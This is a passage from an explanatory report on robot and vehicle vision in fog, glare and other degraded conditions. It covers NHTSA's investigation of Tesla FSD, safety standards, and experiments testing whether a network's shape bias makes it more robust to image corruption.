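Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so no fleet of cars would ever experience such a run. Now suppose that in one encounter in a thousand, a fog bank blinds the camera in every frame. The probability of ten misses in a row is then at least 10⁻³. Milder dependence has a similar effect and is plausible because successive frames look much alike.

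| How the misses occur | Average miss rate | Probability of missing ten frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| In runs, with a 90% chance that another miss follows each miss | 1% | About 1 in 260 |
| Independently, except for a fog bank in one encounter in 1,000 | 1.1% | About 1 in 1,000 |

The three detectors have almost the same average accuracy. At 30 frames a second, ten frames take a third of a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 4.5 metres. In the first case, each extra frame makes the detector a hundred times less likely to miss the pedestrian completely, but in the fog bank extra frames make no difference.

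A second camera doesn't solve the problem either. If two cameras each failed in one encounter in a thousand and their failures were independent, both would fail in only one encounter in a million, but the same fog blinds both. This is one reason to add a sensor, such as radar, that fails in different conditions.

A requirement should therefore cover whole encounters and treat each condition separately. One way to write it is

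rate of harm = n · Σ_c P(c) · P(missed too long | c) · P(harm | missed too long, c)

where n is the number of encounters per hour and the sum runs over conditions such as clear daylight, glare and fog. In the example, the fog bank contributes 0.001 · n times the probability of harm, however good the detector becomes in clear weather. To lower that term, a developer can keep the robot out of fog, make it slow down there or improve what it sees in fog.

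### Using human sight as the standard

The formula doesn't specify which visual changes the detector should handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. They turn this into two requirements that a program can check. The first is that a network must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. The second is that it must keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, as consistently as it does when an image has hardly changed. A developer can check the second requirement on unlabelled images from the robot's own surroundings.

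Both requirements apply only up to the amount of change that people tolerate, so the researchers needed a scale for visual change. They used

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of how good an altered image looks next to the original. It equals 1 when no quality is lost. The researchers set Δ to 0 if people couldn't see the change or if it improved the image.

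The researchers chose which changes to test by starting from a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision and keeping the 954 that concern the image itself. They settled on eight changes: frost, defocus blur, brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. About 2,000 people recruited online then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, the researchers used a statistical test to find the value of Δ at which people's accuracy dropped. For frost it was 0.84, so the first requirement is that a network's accuracy in recognising cars must not fall while Δ is at most 0.84.

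People tolerated blur up to 0.98 but colour jitter, one of the colour changes, only up to 0.48. The blur figure suggests that people can recognise a car with very little of the fine detail that standard CNNs depend on. However, the limits would probably be lower for finer distinctions, because a yes-or-no question about cars is easy.

ImageNet-C does not test noise, defocus blur or frost up to the limit of what people can handle, so a network can do well on it without being reliable over that whole range.

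Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result is less bad than it sounds, because a network fails unless the test shows that it meets the requirements. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%, a drop smaller than the test's statistical uncertainty. With the same uncertainty, a network that lost no accuracy would also have failed. The shortfalls were clearer on the small, blurry photographs of CIFAR-10, where the weakest network lost eight percentage points under changes of contrast.

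The proposal has several gaps as a requirement for robots. It compares a network with its own performance on unaltered images, so a network passes even if it is right only a third of the time before and after the images are altered. A developer would have to add a minimum accuracy. The limits also hold only for one task and one kind of image, and setting new limits requires a new experiment with people. The researchers left out hazards that involve time, such as runs of missed frames, because their alterations apply to single images.

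The principle's largest gap is in conditions where people can't see either, such as dense fog. It sets no requirement for a robot's vision there, but the robot still has to do something.

### Limits on where a robot may work

Developers can also restrict a robot to stated operating conditions, such as particular places, weather, light and tasks. The requirement then applies within those conditions, and the robot must not work outside them. A delivery robot might be allowed to operate only in daylight and when visibility exceeds 50 metres.

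To set such a limit, a developer needs a pass mark. Li, Cao and colleagues set theirs at an F1 score of 0.65, the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached in clear conditions. Vassilev and colleagues used an average confidence of 0.75 for the stop sign, which they say isn't a universal safety benchmark. Both thresholds are reasonable for comparing detectors, but neither is based on an estimate of how many crashes would follow, so a developer who adopted them still wouldn't know whether a detector is safe.

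The boundary-mapping method of Li, Cao and colleagues also shows how much the weather would have to worsen before a detector fails. A detector that scores only slightly above the pass mark can tolerate much thicker fog if its score falls slowly, while one that scores well can fail when the weather worsens slightly. For a robot that can't predict the weather an hour ahead, this margin may matter more than the score.

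Operating limits protect people only if the robot can detect when it has crossed them. Weather can change during a trip, and low sun may dazzle a camera as soon as the robot rounds a bend.

### Noticing degraded vision and stopping in time

A robot can monitor its own vision and, when the image becomes too poor, switch to a safer action such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person. This is less demanding than recognising objects through fog, because the monitor only has to detect that the view is bad. The detector's confidence scores can't serve as the monitor, because objects it misses get no score.

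Rare conditions make the monitor hard to tune. Suppose a fog bank occurs in one encounter in a thousand, and the monitor detects it 99% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters. In a million encounters, it detects 990 of the 1,000 fog banks and raises 9,990 false alarms, about ten for every correct one. If each alarm makes a car brake, the false alarms create a new hazard. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more fog banks.

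Handing control to a person takes time as well. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times for automated cars in California that averaged under a second but could reach eight seconds when the system disengaged. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 107 metres in eight seconds, about four times the full stopping distance of an alert driver on a dry road, so a warning is of little use if the obstacle is already close.

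Stopping isn't always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so there is no evidence that poor visibility caused the stops. But the crashes show that a vehicle on a fast road needs somewhere safe to stop, whereas a warehouse robot can usually stop where it is.

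### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

The largest public case about degraded robot vision concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), opened investigation EA26002 on March 18, 2026, covering 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond.

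EA26002 replaced a preliminary investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2024 over four crashes. By the time NHTSA closed that investigation, it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert about the cameras until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

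In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and introduced a system for detecting degraded vision. It now relies on cameras alone. Tesla started work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum.

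In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests for information, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter still lists nine crashes. It defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

Several of the agency's requests are close to what a well-written requirement would contain. The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise that its view is obscured, then to alert the driver, and then to give up control. It asks how far away FSD can detect an object and, separately, how far away it can classify one, in clear conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real cases. Finally, it asks about a 2024 update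 that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

In its letter, NHTSA singles out a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency calls the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system but doesn't quote it. In August, the agency gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the requests in full, including the one about this document, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

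Tesla says its cameras can handle glare and fog. When an analyst raised sun glare, fog and dust on an investor call in April 2025, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied that glare "does not blind the camera". According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he said that the usual image processing washes out a picture taken towards the sun, but Tesla's software bypasses that step and uses the sensor's direct count of photons. He added that in fog the cars see as well as people do, or probably slightly better. Eleven months later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the photon-counting update or which cars had it. When the agency upgraded its investigation, a step that could lead to a recall, Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg News, whose report appeared in Transport Topics.

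The case is strong evidence for premise 3, because a car acted on images that had become unreliable and a human supervisor received too little warning to compensate. It provides hardly any support for premise 4, because glare, fog and dust weaken the image signal, and a preference for shape can't restore it. If Musk is right about glare, the useful change is to preserve contrast that ordinary processing would discard before the image reaches the network.

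A better network might still have helped in some of the crashes. The agency's documents don't show how much of each vehicle ahead remained visible, and a faint outline could have been enough for a network that used overall shape.

### What standards and laws ask for

Two international standards documents cover this kind of failure in road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, as when low sun dazzles a camera. Manufacturers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their safety requirements, training data and the evidence that they are safe enough. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so neither has its own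 compliance date.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires an autonomous mobile machine either to work in an enclosed zone or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. This requirement is for detection, and a machine can stop for an obstacle without identifying it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 doesn't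 apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

None of the four includes a target for shape bias or an instruction to prefer shape over texture. A maker could use a texture-biased network and still comply by showing that the robot is safe in its operating conditions. Article 15 also does not specify which distribution shifts a system has to withstand, so "an appropriate level of robustness" means little until the maker names them.

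### Robots that can manage with less

An objection to premise 3 is that many robots don't need anything close to human recognition. A robot may move slowly, stay in one known building or only need to avoid bumping into things. Vassilev and colleagues accept a version of this, noting that a warehouse robot in a structured indoor space may manage with a lower confidence threshold than a fast vehicle.

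Speed makes a large difference. The table shows the stopping distance from their formula, assuming a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt, and the share of an object's light that would get through moderately thick fog (β = 0.02 per metre) over that distance.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Light that gets through the fog |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles per hour (walking pace) | 1.5 m | 97% |
| 30 miles per hour | 26 m | 60% |
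| 65 miles per hour | 87 m | 17% |

At walking pace, the robot needs to see only a metre and a half ahead, so fog that would hide a car on a highway hardly matters. Slowing down can therefore improve safety more than a considerably better network would, if the robot's task allows the extra time.

But low speed doesn't limit the harm when others have to react to the robot. In the Tallinn accident, the people hurt were on the bus that braked for the delivery robot. The robot also had to read a signal there, so avoiding obstacles was not enough.

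Working in a known building makes a robot's vision task easier if the objects inside stay the same. Amazon's Robin never leaves its conveyor belt, but it keeps encountering new packaging. Amazon wants high accuracy more to limit costs than to prevent injuries, so the acceptable error rate is a business decision.

Obstacle detection is the easiest task to separate from recognition, since a robot vacuum cleaner can steer around a chair without classifying it. This weakens the case for shape bias as the earlier experiments measured it, because they all scored classification accuracy. Obstacle detection still requires robust vision, however. A detector trained on a fixed list of objects may miss one that isn't on the list, and a glass door or a black box on a dark floor is hard to see even when the robot doesn't need to classify it. A robot arm usually does need recognition, because it has to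 pick up the right object and grip it in a suitable place.

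## Whether a stronger shape bias makes a network more robust

Premise 4 treats shape bias as a cause of robustness. Shape bias could instead be a by-product of the training that makes networks robust, or it could help with only some distribution shifts. Most of the evidence since 2018 counts against it as a general cause. The original result remains influential, and *ODF-Net* (2026) cites it as showing that training on stylised images shifts networks towards shape and makes them more robust.

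### What stylised training achieved

Geirhos and colleagues drew the textures for stylised training from 79,434 paintings. To stylise a photograph, a program runs it and a randomly chosen painting through a CNN and changes each of the photograph's feature maps X to

X̂ = σ(painting) · (X − μ(photo)) / σ(photo) + μ(painting)

where μ is the average of a feature map over all positions and σ is its standard deviation. A second network turns the changed maps back into an image. The averages contain no information about position, so the contours mostly stay in place while the surfaces take on the look of the painting.

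A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after standard training. Its top five predictions included the right class for 83% of ordinary photographs, while the standard network's did so for only 16% of stylised images. The comparison is a little uneven because the network trained on stylised images started from weights pretrained on photographs.

The team tested both networks on photographs with added noise, reduced contrast and several other distortions. The stylised network did better on almost all of them and came close to human performance, although its training images contained none of these distortions. Blur was the exception, which the researchers suggest was because paintings contain too much fine detail and the network relied on sharp edges.

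They also trained networks on stylised images and photographs together. In the table, detection is the score of a Faster R-CNN detector built on each network and tested on PASCAL VOC. The last column is the mean Corruption Error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Detection (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
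| Stylised images | 60.2 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The strongest argument from these results is that a shape bias is the simplest explanation for them. Earlier work had found that training on one distortion generally didn't protect a network against others, but here a single change to the training images helped with many distortions. If shape survives distortion better than texture does, relying on shape would explain this improvement. It would also explain why people cope so well with distorted images and why detectors, whose boxes follow outlines, improved too.

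The first problem for this argument is that the network with the 81% shape bias, in the second row of the table, gained nothing in detection and had a slightly higher corruption error than the standard network. Only the networks that also trained on photographs improved on those two measures. The final round of training on photographs produced the best detector but reversed more than half of the reduction in corruption error, so the most robust classifier was a different network.

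The second network's average combines large changes in both directions. Its error fell from 80% to 71% under Gaussian noise, but rose from 75% to 89% under defocus blur and from 57% to 79% under changes in brightness. It stayed at 66% in fog. This network was 16 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs, so corruption added fewer errors than it did for the standard network, but a robot's developer would still care more about total error.

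On real roads, stylised images added at most one point to the scores of Michaelis and colleagues' detectors.

### Adding shape without variety

Stylised training changes two things at once. Texture stops predicting the class, and the network sees far more varied images. Mummadi and colleagues built several versions of the same photographs to find out which change produces the robustness:

1. **Edge maps.** An edge detector, itself a neural network, traces the contours of a photograph, and a threshold turns the result into pure black and white. Contours remain, without texture or variety of style.
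2. **Stylised photographs.** These follow the recipe of Geirhos and colleagues.
3. **Stylised edge maps.** The program applies a painting's style to the edge map, which adds variety without bringing back the photograph's texture.
4. **Blends.** Each one is the average of a photograph and its stylised edge map, so the original texture returns in weakened form.

They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network of similar design to ResNet-50, on each version for 75 passes, then for another 75 on that version together with ordinary photographs. They trained another network on edge maps first and then on stylised photographs. All the networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly, so differences in accuracy on clean photographs can't explain the results on corrupted images.

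The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, the shape bias calculated from those counts, and the network's average accuracy across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
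| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Blends | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Edge maps more than tripled shape bias but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost three points, whereas accuracy should have risen if shape bias caused robustness. The blends had the weakest shape bias of the five altered versions and gave the best accuracy.

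Mummadi and colleagues describe the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the stylised one. It gave more shape answers, and it also depended more on layout. When they cut photographs into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled the tiles, it recognised 11% of the images, compared with 18% for the stylised network. By the usual formula, however, the stylised network has the stronger shape bias, because it gave almost no texture answers. Whichever network ranks higher, a rise in shape bias from 22% to 75% without any gain in robustness casts doubt on a causal link.

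The pattern held in other networks. With ResNet-50, training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 65 to 164 out of 400, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 58% to 52%. Training on stylised photographs gave 141 shape answers and 78% accuracy. In MobileNetV2 and in a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalisation, edge maps produced fewer shape answers than stylised photographs but far more than ordinary training, and again didn't improve robustness. On a larger set of 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylised training increased shape answers but reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 52% to 48%.

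The researchers attribute the robustness to the variety of styles. They see stylising as a strong form of data augmentation, which means altering training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. It works best when the altered images still resemble photographs, which would explain why the blends did so well. The paintings aren't essential, since photographs restyled after other photographs in the same collection worked nearly as well.

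One objection is that edge maps may teach the wrong kind of shape. A network trained on thin lines could come to depend on small, sharp contours, which noise and blur destroy as easily as texture. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, add that edge maps can't teach a network much about partly hidden objects. Shape bias may also have helped a little, but the unnatural look of the edge maps may have done more harm. The experiment refutes the claim that any increase in shape bias brings robustness, but a network that used the overall form of objects might behave differently.

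### Retuning the normalisation layers

Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether a standard network has to learn new features to become robust or more shape-biased. Most CNNs contain normalisation layers, which bring the values in the feature maps to a common scale, then multiply each map by one learned number and add another. These two numbers act much like the σ and μ of the painting in the stylising formula. To test this, the researchers froze every filter in a network trained on photographs and retrained only these numbers.

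| Retuned on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Accuracy on blurred images | 43% | 77% |
| Frost | Accuracy on frosted images | 67% | 81% |
| Stylised photographs | Accuracy on stylised images | 42% | 68% |
| Stylised photographs | Shape answers out of 400 | 63 | 130 |

Because the filters stayed the same, the network must already have had features that withstand blur, and others that respond to shape, but given them little weight. This agrees with what Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found, that texture-biased networks still carry plenty of shape information. The result doesn't show that giving shape more weight makes a network robust, because the team retuned separately for each corruption and for stylised images. It also doesn't show robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, since each network was tested on the corruption it had trained on. The researchers present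 the retuning as a way to examine what a network has learned.

### Networks taught by other networks

*The Shape of Events* more recently tested whether shape bias and robustness can change independently. It used an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it picks up edges but not uniform surfaces. The researchers first trained a teacher network on event-camera recordings of ImageNet images shown on a monitor. They then trained a ResNet-34 on the ordinary images to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's predictions.

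For comparison, they used a teacher trained on edge maps and another trained on simulated event data, made by subtracting two altered versions of the same photograph. They also trained networks on noisy, stylised and adversarial images. The table gives each network's accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which have shape but little texture, and how many percentage points of accuracy it lost to very fine-grained noise.

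| Training of ResNet-34 | Accuracy on sketches (%) | Points lost to fine noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7 | 29.6 |
| Event-camera teacher | 28.1 | 12.2 |
| Edge-map teacher | 27.9 | 35.5 |
| Imitation-event teacher | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| Noisy images | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Stylised images | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial training | 21.3 | 1.5 |

The edge-map teacher made the network better at recognizing sketches but worse at resisting noise. It also raised the cue-conflict shape bias slightly, from 21% to 27%. The imitation-event teacher had the opposite effect on sketches and noise. Either ability can therefore improve while the other declines, which is hard to explain if shape is what protects a network against noise.

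The event-camera teacher improved both and raised shape bias to 38%. Under heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, the network trained with this teacher kept more of its accuracy than the standard one. It kept less under strong pixelation, which breaks contours into blocks, so a robot that relies on continuous contours is vulnerable to anything that interrupts them.

### Comparing large numbers of networks

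A larger comparison can show whether shape bias and robustness usually go together, though it can't establish a cause. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They ranked the networks by shape bias and by accuracy on several groups of images, then calculated the rank correlations between shape bias and accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A dash marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

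| Test images | All networks | Adversarially trained | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Corrupted or naturally difficult photographs | −0.53 | −0.91 | – |
| Sketches, artistic renditions and stylised images | – | – | 0.41 |
| Adversarial images | 0.47 | – | – |

Among networks that were not adversarially trained, shape bias did not predict how well a network handled corrupted or difficult photographs. It was moderately associated with accuracy on sketches and renditions, but that group also includes stylised photographs, on which networks trained on stylised images have an advantage. The clearest pattern was that more shape-biased networks did worse on ordinary photographs.

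*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It reports a rank correlation of 0.79, across 43 image classifiers, between cue-conflict shape bias and the share of accuracy that survives corruption. But the networks also differed in design, size and training data, and a better network may well score higher on both measures. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared when they compared only networks with the same architecture. Some individual networks also don't fit the pattern. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN, has a shape bias of 35% and kept 78% of its accuracy under corruption, while a version of CLIP has a shape bias of 56% and kept 70%.

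Heinert and colleagues found a better predictor by testing shape and texture separately. To isolate shape, they smoothed each image along its edges but hardly at all across them, which wipes out texture and keeps the contours. To isolate texture, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each one with a random piece of the same image. Their robustness score is

R = (Q_shape + Q_texture) / (2 · Q_original)

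where each Q is the network's accuracy on that version of the images. This score had a rank correlation of 0.95 with robustness to corruption. A network that can use either cue scores well, whichever it prefers when they conflict. The score is partly a robustness test itself, however, because smoothing and rearranging an image are also ways of degrading it, so a high correlation is less surprising than it looks.

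The results were different for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Heinert and colleagues tested 23 segmentation networks on Cityscapes street scenes and the general ADE20k dataset. Their own measure of shape bias, which compares performance on the two versions of the images, had correlations with robustness of 0.81 and 0.75, compared with only 0.57 on each dataset for the combined score R. This result is the most encouraging for anyone building a driving system, because it suggests that the ability to use shape matters more when a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Architecture may again be responsible, though, because the vision transformers in the study were generally both more shape-biased and more robust than the CNNs.

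*Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites et al., 2025) follows a single CLIP model from random weights to its 65th pass through the training data. The model's texture bias and the share of accuracy it lost to noise were both highest early in training and then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. The researchers suggest that both declined because the model moved from simple surface features to more abstract ones. But many things change as a network learns, including its overall accuracy, and any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated. Results from one model therefore can't show whether the two declines share a cause.

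### Which shifts shape helps with

An average over many corruptions can hide cases where shape helps. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases by training two ResNet-50s on 64 kinds of animal and 64 kinds of man-made object. They replaced about half of one network's training images with edge maps or similar contour pictures, and about half of the other's with shuffled patches, which preserve texture but destroy layout.

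They then repeated the comparison with milder changes. One network received images with altered colours and tones, which should make it rely less on surfaces. Another received shifted, slanted or rotated images, which should make it rely less on exact shapes. A third received both kinds of alteration. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Corruption | Contour pictures | Shuffled patches | Altered colours | Altered geometry | Both alterations |
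|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 | 52.7 | 43.0 | 56.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 | 47.6 | 45.5 | 52.6 |
| Fog | 54.6 | 43.6 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

The networks meant to favour shape did better under noise and snow in both comparisons, while those meant to favour texture did better under blur and elastic distortion. Qiu and colleagues explain that blur and distortion change contours more than textures. The motion-blur result is discouraging for moving robots, since the networks meant to favour shape trailed by 16 points in the second comparison. Under fog, they did 11 points better in the first comparison but two points worse in the second.

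These results don't conflict with those of Mummadi and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues compared contours with shuffled patches, whereas Mummadi and colleagues compared them with ordinary photographs, the alternative a developer would use. The second comparison is also a looser test of shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that rotating images by quarter turns didn't change shape bias, so the network with altered geometry may not have favoured texture.

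Another result from Qiu and colleagues is more promising for robots. They trained some networks only on contour pictures and others only on shuffled patches, then tested each on corrupted versions of the kind of picture it was trained on. For man-made objects, the contour networks were right 34% of the time and the patch networks 19%. For animals, the figures were 25% and 28%. Function largely determines the shape of a cup or a chair, while many animals share a body plan and differ in their coats. A warehouse robot therefore has more to gain from shape than a wildlife drone, because it deals mostly with man-made objects.

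Golpayegani and colleagues also found that the benefit of shape bias depends on how the test images are changed. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 image alterations and tested the resulting networks on 17 sets of changed photographs. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five sets with changed styles, such as sketches and silhouettes, and fell on the twelve sets with noise, blur and similar damage. Part of the rise is to be expected, because one of the five sets consists of the cue-conflict images they used to measure shape bias. The fall is harder to dismiss, though it goes against the lower noise errors that Geirhos and colleagues reported for stylised training. Training on stylised images may help with noise for reasons unrelated to shape, as Mummadi and colleagues argue.

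### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples contain tiny changes designed to fool a network. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared three standard CNNs with versions trained on such examples. Average shape bias rose from 25% to 67%. Kim and colleagues found no significant change on their own benchmark, so the older test may exaggerate the increase.

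Even so, the adversarially trained networks got better at recognising silhouettes, which depends on shape. ResNet-50 recognised 22% of them, up from 4%. But its accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 57% to 49%, counting only photographs that both versions of the network had classified correctly when clean. GoogLeNet lost even more accuracy, while AlexNet improved. Chen and colleagues trace the networks' resistance to small changes mainly to smoother filters in the early layers, which stop pixel-level noise from spreading through the network. This filtering doesn't require the network to recognise an object's shape.

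A strong shape bias doesn't protect a network against adversarial examples either. The network trained on stylised images was still easy to fool, and Robert Geirhos told The Register in 2019 that "a shape bias is not a solution to adversarial examples".

### Which version of premise 4 survives

Premise 4 fails as a general causal claim. Researchers have raised shape bias several times over without making networks more robust to corruption, and they have also made networks more robust that became worse at using shape. The by-product account best fits the corruption results that started the debate. Stylised training makes networks more robust mainly because its images are varied, and it increases shape bias because texture no longer predicts the label.

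Being able to recognise objects by shape plausibly still helps a network when their usual texture is missing or different. Results on sketches and silhouettes support this, and the same reasoning should apply to a repainted tram or a box in new packaging. This reasoning gives no reason to expect help with blur, and the evidence on fog is mixed. A network that uses both shape and texture well could also have this advantage without preferring shape.

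The experiments leave largely untested whether using overall form makes a network more robust. Stylised and adversarial training hardly raised scores on the picture pairs of Doshi and colleagues, so most of the networks in this debate probably differ much more in how they use local contours than in how they use overall form. A network that had learned overall form might withstand the loss of fine detail better than any of them.

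A decisive experiment would change shape bias while keeping image variety constant. A researcher could sort the paintings into 20 groups by appearance and assign one group to each of 20 classes. In one training set, every photograph would take its texture from a random group. In the other, it would use its own class's group half the time and a random group otherwise. Both sets would use the same photographs and paintings, and every class would appear in every style. Texture would help predict the label only in the second set, so the network trained on that set should have a weaker shape bias.

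The researcher would then check that the two networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs, and compare them on noise, blur, fog and photographs of objects with new surfaces. If the more shape-biased network did better on all of these, shape bias would be a cause of robustness, whereas equal performance would make it a by-product. An advantage only on new surfaces would support the narrower claim. To test overall form as well, the researcher would need a training method that improves performance on Doshi and colleagues' picture pairs, again without making the training images more varied.

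## Which visual changes make robots fail in experiments

Nearly all the experiments on premise 4 tested how well networks name or locate objects. Since 2023, several teams have instead tested which visual changes stop robots from finishing tasks. They study policies, the networks that turn camera images into movements. In most of their experiments, moving the camera or the target object hurts performance more than changing surfaces or light. New surfaces sometimes cause severe failures too, but direct evidence linking shape bias to a robot's success comes from only three networks.

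### Shape bias and success at robot tasks

In *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pretrained image networks (five ResNets and ten vision transformers). They froze each network and trained a small policy network on top of it to imitate ten demonstrations of a task. The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave, pushing a button and hammering a nail. The team then tested each policy, without further training, in scenes with different lighting, different textures on objects and surroundings, or one, three or nine extra objects.

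They also measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images, using classifiers that other researchers had trained on top of the same networks. Only ten of the 15 networks, three ResNets and seven vision transformers, had such classifiers.

Among the ResNets, those with a higher shape bias succeeded more often in the changed scenes. But there were only three networks, and two rankings of three match perfectly by chance one time in six. Two of the networks had also trained on images with altered colours and added blur, while the third had trained with only crops and flips. The variety of the training images could therefore explain the pattern, as Mummadi and colleagues argue for classifiers.

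Among the vision transformers, shape bias was only weakly related to success. The DINO training method gave ResNet-50 a strong shape bias but didn't give one to the equivalent transformer, which still did much better in the changed scenes. Burns and colleagues suggest that the transformer design may make shape-biased features less necessary.

A better predictor for transformers was how well a network separates an object from its background. In its last layer, a vision transformer gives some patches of the image more weight than others, and the researchers compared the heavily weighted area with the object's true area. The Jaccard index measures the overlap:

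J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of pixels with high weight and B is the set that people have labelled as the object. Suppose the object covers 1,000 pixels, the network gives high weight to 1,200, and the two areas share 800. Together they cover 1,400 pixels, so the index is 800/1,400, or 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match.

The transformers with a high index on ordinary photographs also succeeded more often in the changed scenes, and they held up best as the researchers added distracting objects. This makes sense because a robot arm has to find an object before it can grip it. Shape may still play a role, since separating an object from its background means finding its outline. But a network can find an outline from a difference in colour or texture, so a high index doesn't imply that the network relies on shape when shape and texture conflict.

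Two other results from the same study are relevant to premise 4. A transformer trained on stylised images did well in both familiar and changed scenes, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the stylised images. A small version of DINOv2 did worse than the older DINO transformer in both kinds of scene, although DINOv2 models did well on the shape tests by Doshi and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues.

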